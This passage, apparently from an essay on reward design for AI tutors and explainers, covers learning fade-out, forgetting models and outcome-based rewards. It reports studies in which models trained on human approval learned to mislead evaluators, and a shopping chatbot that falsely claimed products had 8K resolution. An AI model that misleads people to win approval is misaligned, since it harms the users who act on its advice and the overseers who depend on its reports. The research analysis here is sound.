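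The differences between professors were modest, with a professor one standard deviation better than average raising current grades by about 0.05 standard deviations. But an algorithm that chose professors by current grades, ratings or any mix of the two would have tended to pick professors whose students later earned lower grades. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar conflict between ratings and later grades at Bocconi University in Milan.

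Performance in later courses is an attractive measure for tutoring systems because it tests whether students can use what they learned, and schools already record the grades. However, those grades come long after the tutoring, and other teaching in between also affects them.

### Why gains fade

Most educational gains shrink once the extra teaching stops. Jacob, Lefgren and Sims (2010), in *The Persistence of Teacher-Induced Learning*, estimated that at least three-quarters of the gain from having a better teacher in North Carolina's schools disappeared within a year. In Tennessee, children who won a place in the state's preschool programme by lottery were ahead of those who lost the lottery when the programme ended, but behind them by sixth grade.

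The gap can close because tutored students forget or because other students catch up. Suppose tutored students know 60% of a set of skills and a comparison group knows 50%. If the tutored students forget, both groups might be at 50% a year later. If the school teaches everyone the missing skills, both might be at 60%. The effect falls from 10 points to zero in each case, but in the second the tutored students still know as much as they did. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving both groups the same questions again, but school tests usually cover new material each year.

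Sometimes students learned less than the first test suggested. If a tutor drilled the questions on that test, its advantage will vanish on the next one whether or not students forget. The scale can also make an advantage appear to shrink. Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, and differences in knowledge between children grow as they get older, so the same advantage in knowledge is reported as a smaller effect. Cascio and Staiger (2012), in *Knowledge, Tests, and Fadeout in Educational Interventions*, found that this happens but doesn't explain the whole decline in measured effects.

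Teaching can have lasting benefits even when the gain in test scores disappears. Chetty and colleagues (2011) followed children from a class-size experiment in Tennessee into adulthood. The effect of a better kindergarten class on test scores had mostly gone by eighth grade, but the children earned more as adults. The researchers suspect that improvements in habits such as effort and self-control lasted after the academic advantage faded. A test given a year later can expose false benefits, but it may also miss some real ones.

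Fade-out further increases the number of students an algorithm needs to learn from late rewards. Detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, like the one on the Python exam in Taipei, takes about 700 students per group. If three-quarters of that effect fades before the test, detecting the remainder takes 16 times as many, or about 11,000 per group.

### Building forgetting into the objective

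A designer can avoid some of that cost by using a model to predict what students will remember. Atkinson did so in 1972 by counting only permanently learned words. Many later models let memory fade gradually. In a simple version, the chance of recalling a fact *t* days after the last review is

P = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the memory's half-life. A fact with a half-life of five days has a 50% chance of recall after five days and a 25% chance after ten. Successful reviews lengthen the half-life, usually by more if the student had nearly forgotten. The scheduler's job is to spend a limited number of reviews where they will preserve the most knowledge.

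Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014) tested a more detailed model in a middle-school Spanish course, described in *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*. It adds a memory term *m* to the formula from item response theory, with θ again for ability and *b* for difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b + m)))

The memory term depends on how often and how recently the student practised the item, and on how well she did. The software used the model's predictions to choose review items that the student was at risk of forgetting. For comparison, it scheduled some items for review only while the class was on their chapter, and others on the same fixed, spaced schedule for every student. All three methods got the same amount of time.

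On a cumulative exam after the end of the semester, students scored 16.5% higher on material with personalised review than on material reviewed only with its own chapter, and 10.0% higher than on material reviewed on a fixed spaced schedule. These are relative differences, so fixed spacing alone raised scores by about 6%, less than personalisation added. By contrast, choosing hints for each student hardly helped. The difference may arise because two students who need the same explanation of a word can still forget it at very different times.

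Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger trial in an app for the theory part of the German driving test, with about 50,700 learners. Their algorithm chose questions for each session using estimates of what the learner was forgetting. Its users remembered the material about 69% longer than learners whose questions the app chose by simpler rules. If learners under the simpler rules had a 50% chance of recalling a typical answer after ten days, the algorithm's users would have a 66% chance. The algorithm's users were also about 50% more likely to return to the app within four to seven days. But the researchers estimated memory from answers inside the app, so the estimate depends on the learners who came back. They didn't measure whether more people passed the driving test.

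Both trials involved separate facts, the kind of material with which learned policies have had the most success. It would be much harder to model how students forget a method of proof.

The simulation in *PedagoReLearn* left out forgetting. Each simulated student had a mastery level from 0 to 3 for every concept, and a level could rise but never fall. The tutor could teach, quiz or review. It earned 1 point for a right quiz answer, lost 0.2 for a wrong one, lost 1 point for each step and earned 500 when the student had mastered every concept.

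After training, 36 to 39% of the tutor's actions were quizzes and about 30% were reviews, compared with a third each in a fixed sequence. Roediger and Karpicke's results suggest that this small shift towards quizzes could even be good for real students. The deeper problem is that the tutor had no way to learn to space its quizzes, even if it found a good number of them by luck. The simulated student's memory never faded, so reviews had no lost knowledge to restore, and the tutor's information about the student didn't include the time since she last practised.

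A designer who adds a forgetting model, or even a real delayed test, must still choose the date at which memory is measured. Suppose students can either cram the night before an exam, which leaves memories with a half-life of 10 days, or spread the same reviews over the term and finish a week before it, which leaves a half-life of 40 days.

| | Recall on exam day | Recall 60 days later |
|---|---|---|
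| Cramming | 93% | 1% |
| Spread over the term | 89% | 31% |

A tutor rewarded for exam scores would learn to cram, even if the exam came months after the first lesson, because recall on the exam depends on the time since the last review. Like EDUARDO's one-problem lessons, a reward that stops on exam day gives the tutor no incentive to preserve knowledge that students will need afterwards. The designer could instead reward the model's prediction of average recall over the following year, and check the predictions with unannounced tests on a sample of students.

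## What this implies for AI explanations rewarded by their results

Developers usually train a language-model assistant partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that this *reward model* scores highly. The method works much like AXIS's helpfulness ratings on a larger scale, and it has the same weakness, since people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

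The alternative is to reward an explanation by its results. An assistant that explains what it found in an X-ray would be rewarded if the doctor who reads the explanation makes the right diagnosis, whether or not she likes the explanation. Approval is still used as a reward, though. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for example, describes assistants trained to maximise the ratings that simulated users give them during a conversation.

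### What approval can't teach

The best-known warning about rewarding models for human approval is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. People then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

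| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but people approved of them more often. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

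Later work weakens this result a good deal. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories very short. In about 87% of the examples, the remaining text wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward model's input didn't include the story, so it couldn't favour correct answers over plausible ones. Wen's team replied that real evaluators also lack the time to check everything.

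Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the first row with full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tried only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead people. But their results suggest that much depends on whether whoever gives the reward can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Rewarding better decisions has the same requirement, because someone has to know which decision was better.

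### One training cycle

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained explanations directly on people's decisions. Their readers had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The cycle had five steps:

1. The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one from a summary, so they knew who had written every text.
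2. Three language models wrote explanations as lists of cues, each beginning "Look for", without a verdict.
3. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 of the texts, with the cues beside them.
4. The researchers trained a set of small neural networks to predict, from a text and its cues, how likely a person is to answer "AI".
5. Another language model, Qwen 3.6, wrote eight lists of cues for each new text, and training favoured the lists with the highest rewards.

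If *q* is the predicted chance that a reader decides correctly, the reward is

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

with small penalties for long explanations and for drifting too far from the original model. Cues that raise the chance of a right decision from 50% to 80% raise the reward from 0.31 to 0.78. Cues that lower it to 10% bring the reward down to −1.30, so the formula punishes badly misleading explanations much more than it rewards good ones.

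The cycle closely resembles the training of a language-model tutor, here EDUARDO.

| | Tutor | Text-detection explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Messages to a student | Cues for a reader |
| Stand-in for the person | A language model | Networks fitted to human decisions |
| Source of the reward | Answers to an unseen problem | The decision about the text at hand |
| Help available at the test | Only the student's own notes | All the cues |
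| Guard against answer handover | A judge | A format with no verdict |

In an experiment, people who saw the trained explanations correctly judged whether a text was written by AI or a human an estimated 63.7% of the time. That was 8 to 12 points better than with the alternatives, which included training the model on an AI judge's preferences and training it to detect AI text well itself. During data collection, volunteers who saw untrained explanations were right only 51.3% of the time. They labeled 41% of the AI texts as AI, but also 39% of the human ones, so the explanations barely helped them tell the two apart.

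Fitting the stand-in to human decisions was probably important. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, replaced the people in an earlier experiment with open language models. Participants had seen the beginning of an AI's answer and chosen either to rely on it or to look up the answer themselves. The closest model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. For confidently worded answers about philosophy, people relied on the AI 89% of the time, while one model never did and another did 97% of the time. Even the model that best matched the differences between subject areas was off by 8.3 points on average, whereas assuming no differences would have been off by 4.6.

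These were fairly old models, and Wang and Hu did not train them on human choices. The networks that Shu and colleagues used predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on texts outside their training data. But a policy trained against any simulator tends to find the explanations that the simulator scores too highly, as happened with the teaching policies whose own models predicted too much learning. A trial with real readers is therefore as necessary here as a trial with real students is for a tutor.

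### Feedback after the consequences

In text detection, the right answer is known as soon as the reader decides, but most advice takes longer to prove good or bad. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the consequences of advice before asking for feedback. Its chatbot advises customers on products whose features only the chatbot can see. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. In training, a language model plays the customer, picks one of three products or none, finds out whether its choice met the requirement, and only then judges the chatbot.

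The reward is still an opinion, but the chatbot has less influence over it. A customer who gives feedback straight away has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can make that guess too optimistic by exaggerating, but it can't change what a separate simulation shows afterwards.

Liang and colleagues scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product that failed the requirement as −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. They then tested two chatbots on 200 people.

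| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not differ clearly between the two chatbots, even though customers who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example from training, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution.

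The tutoring studies showed that an early measure can rank methods in the wrong order. This experiment shows that the same can happen with a simple kind of advice. It used only ten shopping scenarios, and the consequence was a single hidden fact that took minutes to reveal. Buyers learned only whether the product met their requirement, and people who bought nothing learned nothing new. Such feedback could miss a chatbot that steers people towards needlessly expensive products or scares them away from good ones.

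Real consequences also depend on luck. Suppose a good treatment cures 60% of patients and a poor one 50%, and a better explanation raises the share of patients who choose the good treatment from 50% to 70%. The cure rate rises only from 55% to 57%. By the formula used for CK-12's hints, detecting the change in choices takes about 90 patients per explanation, while detecting the change in cures takes about 9,700. Rewarding the choice takes far less data, but it makes the choice a proxy for the cure, and that proxy is only as good as the evidence that the first treatment is better.

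### Optimising for accuracy or for learning

An adviser can also choose how much help to give. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained policies for a task in which people pick the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. On each question, the policy could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that shows both. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the questions.

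First, 142 people answered questions with randomly chosen help. The researchers then applied Q-learning to the records, with the reward

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and *d* is 1 if she later answers a question on the same concept correctly without help. They set λ to 0 to train for accuracy and to 1 to train for learning. Their solution to credit assignment was simple. Each person got only one kind of help with a concept between two tests, so they credited that help with her next test result on the concept.

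The policies were tested in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people with the policy trained for accuracy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In one group in the first experiment, people and AI together got 75% right, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone.

However, the researchers told the policy whether the AI was right on each question, and it often withheld help when the AI was wrong. They acknowledge that giving it this information is unrealistic. A deployed system would have to estimate its own uncertainty instead, so its advantage would probably be smaller.

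Training a policy to improve learning mostly failed. In the first experiment, people with the learning policy did better on later unaided questions than people with the accuracy policy, but only if they scored low on *need for cognition*, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Even these people learned no more than low scorers who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger experiment, people with the learning policy did not learn significantly more than people with any other policy.

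Buçinca and colleagues blame a weak signal and a lack of actions that reliably teach. Both problems also occur in tutoring. The unaided tests had only six questions in the first experiment and nine in the second, which makes small gains hard to detect. The tests also came at the end of the same session, so they couldn't measure what people remembered later.

### When an explanation simply states the verdict

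Giving away the answer is usually a failure for a tutor, but it can be all an adviser needs to do. Someone who wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous needs a clear answer more than a lesson about mushrooms, so the tutoring evidence on giving away answers doesn't apply to her.

A verdict does affect how carefully people think. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who can accept an AI's recommendation or work out the answer herself at an effort cost *c*. If a right answer is worth γ and a wrong one costs β, accepting is the better choice whenever

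P(AI right) ≥ P(she is right) − c / (γ + β)

With γ and β both at 1 and an effort penalty of 0.2, a person who would be right 85% of the time on her own should accept advice that is right only 75% of the time. The extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her, so accepting the advice isn't careless, but that accuracy may still be worth the effort to her patients or her employer.

A reward for correct decisions can encourage this deference. Suppose readers always follow the AI's advice when given one style of explanation, but with another style they follow 95% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice.

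| Share of right decisions | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Readers always follow | 90% | 70% |
| Readers sometimes reject the advice | 89.5% | 78.5% |

Training on cases where the AI is right 90% of the time would slightly favour the first style, which does much worse on harder cases. A tutor in a maths course rarely has this problem, because the exercises come with known answers. An adviser's designers can reduce it by training on equal numbers of cases where the AI is right and wrong. The second style would then score 67.5%, compared with 50% for the first.

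Leaving out the recommendation may not be enough to stop people from deferring. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. Both results only just reached statistical significance. They suggest that someone can think about a misleading explanation and still find it convincing.

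The cue lists in the text-detection study could also give away the model's verdict. A model that recognises AI writing could list only cues that point to AI, and readers could learn to infer the answer from the list without examining the text. Researchers could check for this by showing people the cues without the text and testing whether they can still tell who wrote it.

The reward is also the same whether a cue is true or false, as long as it leads readers to the right decision. EDUARDO's judge rejects false statements, but this is much easier in school maths, where it can check each step, than in advice about a career or an illness.

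### New cases and tests without help

Tutoring research gives good reasons to test explanations on cases outside the training data. Success on the problem a student has just discussed overstates what she has learned, and tutoring policies can overfit the records they were trained on. Shu and colleagues kept each post and its AI version in the same set when they divided their texts. But all the AI texts were GPT-5.4 rewrites of Reddit posts. Essays by another model would be a better test of transfer.

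Readers have to judge new cases without help to show whether they have become better judges, because an adviser could otherwise give them a verdict on each case. The tutoring evidence strongly supports such tests where the aim is to learn. The Turkish students with ordinary GPT-4 did better than others in practice but worse in the exam.

The comparison applies less closely to working professionals. The students were learning the material for the first time or reviewing it, while an experienced radiologist already has the skill and might lose it through lack of use. Measuring that loss would take repeated tests over months and a comparison group that kept working without the AI, since a test at the end of a single session would hardly detect it.

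### Different explanations for different people

In CK-12's data, choosing a good hint for each question seemed to matter more than matching hints to students. Studies of decision support have found something similar, but the evidence is less settled.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a contextual bandit that starts with no information about a person and learns which kind of support helps her. After each decision, it receives feedback on whether she was right and estimates her chance of error on similar cases with each kind of support. The study tested Modiste on 80 people, using two tasks.

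In the first, 30 people identified animals in pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction or with other people's opinions. The version of Modiste that used each person's most similar past cases led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed form of support. It also beat a single policy based on ten earlier participants. But the researchers had made the model reliable on deer and cats, and other people's opinions reliable on horses and frogs. The best support therefore depended mainly on the picture and would have been much the same for everyone, so a better policy for the whole group might have matched Modiste. Only five people tested each method, which also makes the comparison less reliable.

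In the second task, 50 people answered questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without an answer from a language model. Most people did better with the model's answers, and Modiste did no better on average than always showing them. But it learned to withhold them from some people who were good at mathematics, the model's weak subject. There would probably be fewer such cases with a modern language model.

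Need for cognition looked more promising as a basis for personalising help. Buçinca and colleagues' learning policies differed between people with high and low need for cognition by more than chance would explain, while their accuracy policies did not. But the learning policies failed to improve learning in the larger experiment, so it's unclear whether the difference was useful.

Personalised explanations may still be useful despite these results. CK-12's students were at broadly similar stages and mostly answered recall questions. An explanation of a blood test might have to serve both a haematologist and a frightened patient, who differ far more than two biology students do. Based on the tutoring evidence, designers should first find the best explanation for each case, then test whether adapting it to the reader adds anything.

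### Choosing between aided and unaided decisions

When someone needs a good result once and will have help if the question comes up again, an AI explanation should be rewarded for the quality of the decision it helps them make, judged by their own aims. A person appealing against a parking fine doesn't need to become good at appeals. Making her practise would waste her time, and a delayed test would measure a skill she never wanted. Decision quality is harder to define than a test score, because two people with the same facts can reasonably choose different medical treatments or televisions.

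An unaided test is the right target when the person will later have to decide alone. That includes medical students, new employees and anyone whose system might fail during an emergency. Suppose stating a verdict makes 90% of aided decisions right and leaves people at 60% on their own, while an explanation that teaches gives 80% and 70%. If a person will have the adviser for a share *s* of her future decisions, the two approaches have expected accuracies of

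verdict: 0.9s + 0.6(1 − s)

teaching: 0.8s + 0.7(1 − s)

The verdict is better if she has help more than half the time. With real numbers the threshold could be anywhere, and a designer would have to measure both kinds of accuracy to find it.

People who supervise an AI need a different test, even if the AI is always available. Their job is to catch its mistakes, but if it is usually right, they can get a high average accuracy by approving everything. They should be tested on cases that include plenty of AI errors, with the explanations they would normally have. Their score should count both the mistakes they miss and the correct work they reject. Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had this kind of task, and the important measure was how often they could tell good answers from bad ones.

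Some jobs call for more than one of these tests. A pilot who normally flies with automation needs to make good decisions on today's flight, notice when the automation is wrong, and be able to land without it. If she flies manually only twice a year, a test of her manual landing should come about six months after her last practice, because she has that long to forget between manual flights.
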